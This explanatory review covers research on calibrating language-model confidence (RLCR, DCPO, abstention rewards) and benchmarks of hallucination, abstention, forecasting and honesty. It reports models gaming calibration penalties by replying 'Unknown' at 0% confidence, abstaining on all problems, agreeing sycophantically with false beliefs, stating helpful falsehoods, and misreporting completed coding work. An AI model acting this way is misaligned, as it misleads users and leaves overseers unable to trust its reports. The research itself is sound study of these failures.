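Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. The trained model got 63.0% of the questions right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores. Its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 37 points (ECE), its squared error would be 1 on each wrong answer and 0 on each right one (Brier score), and its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC).

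In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence while training Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, on maths problems with an algorithm called GRPO. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times (eight in this case) and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. On the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition for American school students, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

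Ma and colleagues think this follows from the reward itself. The reward is highest when all of the model's probability is on correct responses, and one way to achieve this is to put it all on a single correct response. They claim that every optimum does this, but their appendix shows that any spread over correct responses scores equally well, so the reward allows extreme confidence but doesn't require it.

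Ordinary RLVR does not always raise the ECE. In Ma and colleagues' maths tests, the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 because accuracy rose by 11 points, moving closer to the stated confidence. The ECE also fell on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37. But on six datasets that Damani and colleagues had not used in training, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. AUROC fell in both studies, which means the models' confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

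Ma and colleagues prefer a different measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and by this measure overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. These figures deserve little weight. The measure omits some of the ECE's terms, none of which can be negative, so it cannot exceed the ECE. But the ECE reported for the same trained model is 0.248, which is lower than 0.362.

### Adding a Brier penalty

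Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it also depends on the model's stated confidence. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If the model states confidence q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, these rewards are 0.96 and −0.64.

It is not obvious that this is safe. A model could avoid the penalty completely by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The correctness reward averages p, and the Brier penalty averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecast. The expected reward is therefore

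p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by reporting q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

Researchers tested RLCR by training a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model sometimes had both, sometimes one and sometimes neither. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then gave its confidence as a number. The researchers also tried leaving the ordinarily trained model unchanged and training a second model to predict when the first would be right.

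| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RLVR plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and raised it by 2.3 points on the other datasets. When the researchers trained on maths problems instead, RLCR cut expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and they report that accuracy matched that of ordinary training.

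The row with the second model shows that calibration can improve without reducing accuracy. The second model changes only the confidence attached to each answer, so the share of correct answers stays the same. The disadvantage is the expense of training and running two models.

Calibrated confidence can raise accuracy. If a model answers the same question several times, a developer can pick the answer with the highest stated confidence or give confident answers more weight in a vote. Damani and colleagues found that using the stated confidence of a model trained with RLCR this way improved both accuracy and calibration.

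One variant of RLCR did lose accuracy. Before RLCR, the researchers trained the model to imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written with the help of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the best calibration in the maths experiment, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. The researchers suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget some of what it knew. RLCR without that stage kept its accuracy, which suggests that the imitation caused the drop, not the calibration reward.

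### Penalties that make wrong answers pay

The Brier penalty works partly because it never exceeds 1, the reward for being right. The logarithmic penalty is also strictly proper but has no upper limit. Under it, a right answer given with confidence q earns 1 + ln q, and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). A model that has an even chance of being right and honestly reports 50% earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. It would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which earns ln 1, or 0.

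Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same problem on a smaller scale. The table shows an honest model's expected reward under each reward function. Whenever that figure is below zero, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward.

| Chance of being right | Right answers only | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
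| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues trained three small models with a range of rewards to test whether they exploit this. The figures below are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, and on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The "hybrid" reward gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

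| Reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 53.1% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 51.1% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty, scaled down | 53.3% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Hybrid | 33.1% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

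On HotpotQA, the doubled Brier penalty eliminated about a sixth of the right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, as one would expect if a model stopped trying to answer questions it had a poor chance of getting right. Near the end of training, some models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The incentive cannot fully explain the collapse on DeepMath, because the models also stopped trying problems they could have solved, where an attempt would still have earned more reward than giving up.

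When Tan and colleagues divided the logarithmic penalty by about 5.3, accuracy recovered completely. The reward for being right then outweighed the penalty at almost every level of confidence. When they used a calibration penalty with no reward for right answers, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset, even with the Brier penalty.

They also proved that the safe rewards are closely related to the exam rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Suppose a model takes this exam at every threshold t between 0 and 1 and answers only when its stated confidence exceeds t. If the examiner weights each threshold by 2(1 − t), the model's total score equals the RLCR reward, so rewarding calibration in this way is equivalent to penalising wrong answers across all these thresholds.

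### How much accuracy RLCR loses

An ideal learner would lose no accuracy under RLCR, but real models trained with it usually get slightly fewer answers right. Ma and colleagues found lower accuracy on maths and programming, while *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) found both gains and losses.

| Study | Model | Task | Ordinary RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
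| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Five maths tests | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Five maths tests | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Three programming tests | 51.4% | 48.2% |
| Puri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Medical diagnosis | 50% | 55% |
| Puri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 19% | 17% |
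| Puri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Programming | 29% | 27% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% |

The 3.9-point loss for Qwen3-8B on maths is measured against the ordinary model's accuracy when it isn't asked for its confidence, which is 60.4%. When Ma and colleagues asked it to add a confidence, its accuracy fell to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. The calibration reward played no part in that drop, which came from a kind of request that was absent from the model's training. The right baseline for RLCR is therefore 57.4% for someone who needs the confidence and 60.4% for someone who doesn't.

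Against that lower figure, RLCR loses accuracy only on the hardest tests. It scored 2.2 points higher than the ordinary model on MATH-500, a set of easier problems, and 3.0 and 1.6 points higher on two years of another school competition, the AMC. It scored 7.2 points lower on the 2024 AIME and 4.2 points lower on the 2025 AIME, but an AIME year has only 30 problems, so 7.2 points is about two problems. Still, Qwen3-14B lost accuracy on all five tests, and in the comparison by Tan and colleagues RLCR scored 0.1 to 2.1 points lower than ordinary training on nine of ten groups of questions, so a small loss of accuracy seems more likely than none.

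### A proof that accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that the conflict between accuracy and calibration is fundamental. Their proof uses the gradient of each, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights increases it fastest. They conclude that in an overconfident model, the two gradients point in opposing directions.

For each response a model might give to a question, let R be 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ be the model's confidence in it. The model's accuracy, r, is the average of R over all such responses, and its overall confidence, c, is the average of φ. Ma and colleagues assume that c is greater than r, and that confident responses are right more often than hesitant ones, so the covariance of R and φ is positive.

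To become calibrated, such a model has to bring its confidence down. It can do this by giving its confident responses less often. But those are the responses most likely to be right, so accuracy falls too. In symbols, they find that the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when the gradients conflict, equals

−ℓ′ × Cov(R, φ)

where ℓ′ is the rate at which the calibration penalty grows as c rises. For an overconfident model ℓ′ is positive, so the whole expression is negative.

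The argument omits the other way to close the gap, which is to become more accurate. If a model claims 90% confidence and is right 40% of the time, raising its accuracy to 50% shrinks the gap from 50 points to 40 with no change in confidence. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues define the penalty as a function of both c and r, but count only the effect of changing c. They justify this by citing an "Assumption 3", although they list only two assumptions.

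Restoring the missing term reverses the result. The calculation that follows is not in their paper. Take the squared gap, (c − r)², as the penalty. The gradient that reduces it is

2(c − r) × (gradient of r − gradient of c)

In the inner product that Ma and colleagues use, multiplying the gradients of two averages gives the covariance of the two quantities. The gradient of r multiplied by itself therefore gives the variance of R, and the inner product of the accuracy gradient and the calibration gradient is

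2(c − r) × (Var R − Cov(R, φ))

The variance of R is r(1 − r). The covariance is r(1 − r) times the difference between the average confidence of right responses and that of wrong ones. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so this difference can't exceed 1, and the covariance can't exceed the variance. When c is greater than r, the inner product is zero or positive, so the two gradients don't conflict.

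Suppose the model is right 40% of the time, and its confidence averages 95% when it is right, about 87% when it is wrong, and 90% overall. The covariance between confidence and correctness is 0.02, and the variance of correctness is 0.24. The term that Ma and colleagues keep contributes −0.02, and the one they drop contributes +0.24.

Their result would hold if the training method treated the model's accuracy as a fixed target, which may be the missing assumption. Both calculations also assume that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. In a real network, all the responses depend on the same weights, so the two goals could still interfere with each other in ways that neither calculation captures.

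### How training can lose accuracy anyway

RLCR penalises each answer separately, which creates a milder tension that the calculation above doesn't cover. A right answer at confidence q gets a penalty of (1 − q)² and a wrong one gets q², so below 50% confidence the wrong answer gets the smaller penalty. The correctness reward always makes up for this, but only just when confidence is low, because a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one overall, compared with 1 more under ordinary RLVR. On a problem where the model correctly states 10% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, a fifth of the difference under RLVR.

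The most likely answer is still the best one to give, but the incentive to find it is weaker on hard problems. At 10% confidence, the hybrid reward for a right answer is only about 0.1 higher than for a wrong one. This may explain why accuracy under that reward fell 20 points on the easy DeepMath problems and 13 on the hard ones, although the reward passes every test of safety that Tan and colleagues set. Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which cancels part of the difference between right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues switched that step off, so the explanation fits their results better than it fits the losses on the AIME.

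Giving one reward to the whole response causes a second problem. Suppose a model fails a hard problem in all eight attempts. Under ordinary RLVR, every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Under RLCR, the attempt with the lowest stated confidence earns the most, and GRPO reinforces everything in it, including its faulty reasoning.

Ma and colleagues address this problem with a method they call DCPO. The model writes its reasoning and answer, followed by a marker and its confidence. Training rewards the reasoning and answer only for being right, and the confidence only for being close to a target. The target is halfway between the result of that attempt (1 or 0) and the share of the group's attempts that were right. If three of eight attempts succeed, the target is about 0.69 for each successful attempt and 0.19 for each failed one.

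| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy on five maths tests | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Ordinary RLVR, asked for confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO matches the 60.4% accuracy that ordinary training reaches when the model isn't asked to state its confidence. Ma and colleagues stress that the ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128, but the 0.435 is for the model before any of this training. DCPO is only slightly better calibrated than RLCR, and its main advantage is in accuracy. Most of that advantage comes from separating the rewards, since the same method without the separation scored 3.5 points lower. Directing each reward to a different part of the response recovered the lost accuracy, which suggests that calibration and accuracy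 are not fundamentally at odds.

DCPO's confidence reward has its own flaw. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model can't tell whether this attempt is right, the target will be 0.85 with probability 0.7 and 0.35 otherwise. Stating 70% gives an average distance of 0.21, while stating 85% gives 0.15, so the reward encourages the model to overstate its confidence. Ma and colleagues' proof that the confidence converges to the right value assumes a strictly proper score. Squaring the distance and using the result of the attempt as the target would have met that assumption.

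Other groups have also traced the losses to details of training. *UCPO*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes them to the way training compares uncertain answers with definite ones, and normalises the rewards for each separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's combination of correctness and Brier score and also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning. It aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for some loss.

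Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, improved calibration without rewarding the model for it. They asked the model to predict whether each attempt would succeed, then gave extra weight in training to the attempts it had predicted wrongly. On science questions, 23.9% of predicted successes turned out to be failures at the end of training, compared with 34.2% without the extra weight. Average accuracy was 64.0% with the extra weight and 63.0% without it. When randomly chosen attempts got the extra weight instead, accuracy rose to 65.4%, but 33.3% of predicted successes were still failures. Choosing the wrongly predicted attempts therefore seems to explain the improvement in calibration but not the gain in accuracy.

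### How accuracy could fall while the Brier score improves

In principle, RLCR could also make a model less accurate while improving its Brier score. Averaged over many questions, the RLCR reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. If accuracy falls from 40% to 38% while the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.15, the reward rises from 0.20 to 0.23, so training favours the change. A small network might reach this point because it learns to recognise its errors faster than it learns to avoid them. Such a loss of accuracy is consistent with the result that the most likely answer has the highest expected reward, because that result compares possible answers to one question given what the model already knows, and training can change what the model is good at.

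Such a loss of accuracy would come from the relative weights the reward gives to accuracy and calibration, and from the limits of the network. A developer who cares more about accuracy could increase the weight on right answers, or stop training once accuracy begins to fall.

### Calibrated sampling

Calibration lowers accuracy when researchers measure a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree. By that measure, a model is calibrated only if it gives each answer as often as that answer would be right.

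Suppose one diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A model calibrated in this way gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, so a single reply is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A model that always gives the first diagnosis is right 60% of the time, but because its replies never vary, they suggest 100% confidence. Some of the accuracy that RLVR adds may come from giving the most likely answer more often.

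A developer can avoid the loss by sampling many answers and using the most common one, but this takes more computation. Puri and colleagues instead trained a model to list three answers in one reply, with a confidence for each, and extended the RLCR reward to the whole list. On medical cases where several diagnoses could be acceptable, the lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when an RLCR model gave three separate replies. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model. On programming tasks, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%. This training can therefore make a model's top answer more or less accurate, depending on the task.

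### Right answers withheld

A model can also score lower because it declines questions it might have got right. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to do this. A right answer earned 1, an error earned 0, and "I don't know" earned c, a value between 0 and 1. Answering therefore maximizes expected reward only when the model's chance of being right exceeds c.

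The goal of this reward was reasonable, but standard training methods sometimes failed to reach it and produced a model that never answered. When c was 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B learned to abstain on every training problem. Early in training, its chance of success on most problems was below 40%, so abstaining earned more reward on average. Once it almost always abstained, it attempted too few problems for training to improve its answers. On a simpler maze task, the same thing happened at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards.

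Arora and colleagues' remedy was to maximise

(1 − c) × log P(right answer) + c × log P(no error)

The logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so training still pushes a model strongly toward right answers when it has almost stopped giving them. With this objective and the same value of c, Qwen3-1.7B answered 21% of the training problems correctly and abstained on 58%.

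Researchers trained a single Qwen3-4B model to answer at five levels of caution, set by an instruction in the prompt. On three years of AIME problems, its error rate was 79.1% when it was told always to attempt an answer and 8.9% under the most cautious instruction. The share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so the model avoided about 23 errors for each right answer it gave up. Both sets of results come from the same trained model, so they don't show whether a model trained only to be right would have given more right answers than this one did under either instruction.

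In Minesweeper, caution improved performance as well as reliability. Qwen3-4B had to clear a grid without uncovering a mine, and it could make safe moves that left the puzzle unfinished. With c at 0.5, it solved 77.4% of the puzzles and hit a mine in 6.0%, while a model rewarded only for solving them solved 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves kept the game in positions from which the model could still win. With c at 0.25, however, it solved 66.0%, slightly fewer than the model rewarded only for solving puzzles.

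The 3.1-point loss on the AIME differs in kind from the losses under RLCR or the doubled Brier penalty. The same model gives the missing answers when instructed to be optimistic, so it can still find them. Users who can easily check answers can ask for all of them, while others may prefer the cautious setting.

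## Do more accurate models turn out better calibrated and more honest?

Early evidence suggested that people could put more trust in the confidence and reports of models that know more. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions and then estimate the probability that their own answers were true. Larger models were better at judging their answers. But companies now train their models much further after pretraining, and that training can teach a model to answer even when it has good reason to doubt its answer.

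### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) separately measures how much a model knows and how often it answers wrongly when it doesn't know. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of a kind of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another language model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

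Jackson and colleagues report three main figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right.
- **The Omniscience Index** is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. It runs from −100 to 100.

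The index uses the exam rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend. A wrong answer loses one point, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original results.

The table shows four of those models. Jackson and colleagues reported all four accuracies, the index for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the hallucination rates for the other three. The remaining figures follow from the definitions.

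| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but still had a better index score.

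A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. Excluding partly right answers, about 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with about 44% of GPT-5's. Haiku had a lower hallucination rate because it gave far fewer answers. In the September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer almost all questions.

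*KGHaluBench* (2026) used a different method and found the same separation in small models. It asks models about people, places and other entities, and classifies each response as a match with the entity's description, a hallucination or an abstention. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on fewer than 3%. Models can also abstain too often, as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did when they each declined about half of the questions.

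None of these figures measures honesty in the strict sense, because a wrong answer counts as a hallucination even if the model believed it.

### The model that knows most

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the test that leaves out questions most models now answer correctly. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, at 54. If the index still equals right answers minus wrong ones, the two models compare as follows.

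| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% | 54 |

When Fable 5.1 doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-ninth of the time for Carbon.

Accuracy also depends partly on how often a model guesses, so Carbon's 59% may understate its knowledge. If Carbon guessed at all 36 questions it left blank, it would have to get about a quarter of them right to catch up with Fable. That seems unlikely. When Kalai and colleagues pushed GPT-5-mini to answer questions it would otherwise have left blank, about 9% of the extra answers were right. That was a different model on a different test, but at a similar rate Carbon would gain only about three points, so Fable's lead probably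 reflects greater knowledge.

Which of the two is more useful depends on how bad an error is. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.54 points. Above that, Carbon does.

### From one release to the next

Models from different companies differ in many aspects of their training. Comparing one company's models over time removes some of these differences, and shows no fixed relationship between how much a model knows and how much it guesses.

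On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 got 39% of questions right in November 2025. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but it ranked third on the benchmark's index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Its score of 20 implies that it answered 37 of every 100 questions wrongly. That is about 86% of the questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate slightly above GPT-5's. GPT-5.5 was therefore more accurate than GPT-5 but no more likely to decline a question it couldn't answer correctly.

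GPT-6 Astra scored 44 in September. Artificial Analysis did not list it among the three most accurate entries, so it answered at most 65% of questions correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to at most 21%, and its hallucination rate was at most about 60%.

| OpenAI model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 86% |
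| GPT-6 Astra (high) | at most 65 | at most 21 | at most 60% |

GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 despite a higher hallucination rate, because it answered more questions correctly and so had fewer left to get wrong. A company advertising the drop in wrong answers as an improvement and a critic citing the higher hallucination rate as a decline would both be telling the truth.

Google reduced guessing between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro with almost no change in how much the model knew. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the index at launch, mainly because of its accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%, but the newer model scored 33 on the index. Wrong answers had fallen from roughly 40 per 100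 questions to about 22. Since accuracy did not rise, Gemini 3.1 Pro must have declined or only partly answered most of the questions it stopped getting wrong.

Anthropic's models moved the other way, becoming more accurate but hallucinating at a higher rate. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the company's lead to low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, relied on accuracy. A year later, Fable 5.1 led on accuracy but had a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had in 2025. Its index score was still much higher because it answered nearly twice as many questions correctly. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 on the October version of the index and gets at most 66% of questions right, so its hallucination rate is at most a little over half.

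These rates also describe different sets of questions. Claude 4.1 Opus missed 64% of the original test and Fable about a third, and models may find it harder to recognise their ignorance on the questions Fable still misses. For example, a model can easily decline to name the judge in a court case it has never heard of, but if it has read several articles about the case, it may come up with a plausible wrong name. A rising hallucination rate might therefore reflect harder remaining questions, a greater readiness to guess, or both. Testing two models only on questions that both fail to answer correctly would help to separate these explanations.

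General ability is also a poor guide. Jackson and colleagues compared the index with their company's measure of overall capability, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the general measure but hallucinated often. The older Llama 3.1 405B did better on the index than several models with higher general scores.

### Questions with no answer, and confidence in wrong ones

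While AA-Omniscience consists of questions that have answers, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta built *AbstentionBench* (2025) from questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or concern something nobody knows. For example, a model told that Maria bought three boxes of pencils and asked how many pencils she has should reply that it depends on how many are in a box.

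AbstentionBench tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that making models larger helped little. Further training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is concentrated. This is what one would expect when training rewards only a final answer and nearly all the practice problems have one. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different for 2026 models. A capable recent model can leave many questions unanswered, as Gemini 4 Carbon does, but recognising that one lacks a fact is a different skill from recognising that a question has no answer.

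*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, science and the humanities, requires models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups, which gives large gaps more weight than ordinary ECE does. When the test appeared in early 2025, leading models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 70%.

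On a test this hard, calibration error falls almost automatically as models learn more. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right 5% of the time. Its calibration error is 85 points. If a later version still gives 90% but is right 45% of the time, the error falls to 45 points, even though the model is no better at recognising its mistakes. Ordinary RLVR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA in the same way. A developer would also need to report the AUROC to show that self-knowledge had improved.

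### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting tests use proper scores, which don't reward guessing, and the events haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench*, which began in 2024, compares language models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past tournaments. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Developers have released several generations of models since then.

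A forecaster can improve its Brier score through better calibration, by correcting for past errors, or through better resolution, which requires information about the events themselves. The clearest evidence on which of the two separates models from people comes from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), in which Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news articles, reasoned about them and combined several forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.179, worse than the 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on prediction websites. The system was nearly as well calibrated as the crowd, so most of the gap must have been in resolution.

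Later gains did not necessarily come from resolution as well. A new model might forecast better because it has more information about politics, because its developers gave it better search, or because its forecasts are less overconfident. ForecastBench also includes questions from prediction markets, and some versions of the test give the model the market's current forecast. A model that copied this forecast would match the market's calibration and resolution without any other information about the event. Reporting the parts of the Brier score separately, and withholding the market's forecast from the models, would show how much the models themselves contributed.

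### Training for warmth and helpfulness

Developers also train models for qualities unrelated to accuracy, which can change how truthful the models are. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher fine-tuned five models to reply more warmly. On tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

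The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so they had probably not lost the knowledge. It seems more likely that they had learned to put the user's feelings first. The researchers compared each model with its own original, which gives much better evidence about cause than comparing models from different companies. The result also suggests that a developer who checked only the standard tests could damage a model's truthfulness without noticing.

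Training for human approval can have the opposite effect. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) had models play a tour guide advising a tourist who must pick one of three mushrooms. The guide knows how much each colour and texture adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. It may make one statement, true or false, such as "Spots are +1".

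In this game, a false statement can help the tourist. The researchers assume that the tourist multiplies each mushroom's expected value by a constant, which represents how carefully the tourist chooses, and picks each mushroom with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. Suppose the constant is 1, only the best of three mushrooms has spots, and spots are worth +1. If the guide says "Spots are +1", the tourist expects values of 1, 0 and 0, and picks the best mushroom with probability e/(e + 2), or about 58%. If the guide falsely says "Spots are +2", the probability rises to e²/(e² + 2), or about 79%.

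Liu and colleagues scored a guide's honesty by whether its statement was true, and its helpfulness by the expected value of the mushroom the tourist would pick after hearing it. They tested Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA 2 70B before and after RLHF, which made both models more honest and more helpful.

Liang and colleagues found the reverse in their shopping assistant. The two results are compatible because RLHF trains a model to do whatever its raters reward. The shopping assistant had learned to satisfy customers immediately, while Mixtral and LLaMA had ordinary training as general assistants.

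Asking the models to reason before speaking made them more helpful but often less honest. Liu and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to honesty and helpfulness, and found extremely strong evidence that reasoning shifted the weight towards helpfulness in four of the seven models. With reasoning, most models made more false statements, and far more of those statements were helpful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful throughout and were generally helpful, so at least in this game a more capable model could find statements that were both truthful and helpful. These models date from 2023, and the game restricted the guide to one stylised sentence about mushrooms, so it couldn't add a qualification as a chatbot can.

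### What the laboratories found in 2026

The developers' own safety documents come closer to measuring strict honesty, because they examine whether a model truthfully reports what it has just done. If a model says it ran a test when it didn't, it is very unlikely to be repeating a popular myth.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI also gave both models coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims to have completed or checked something they hadn't. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was missing, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to report this.

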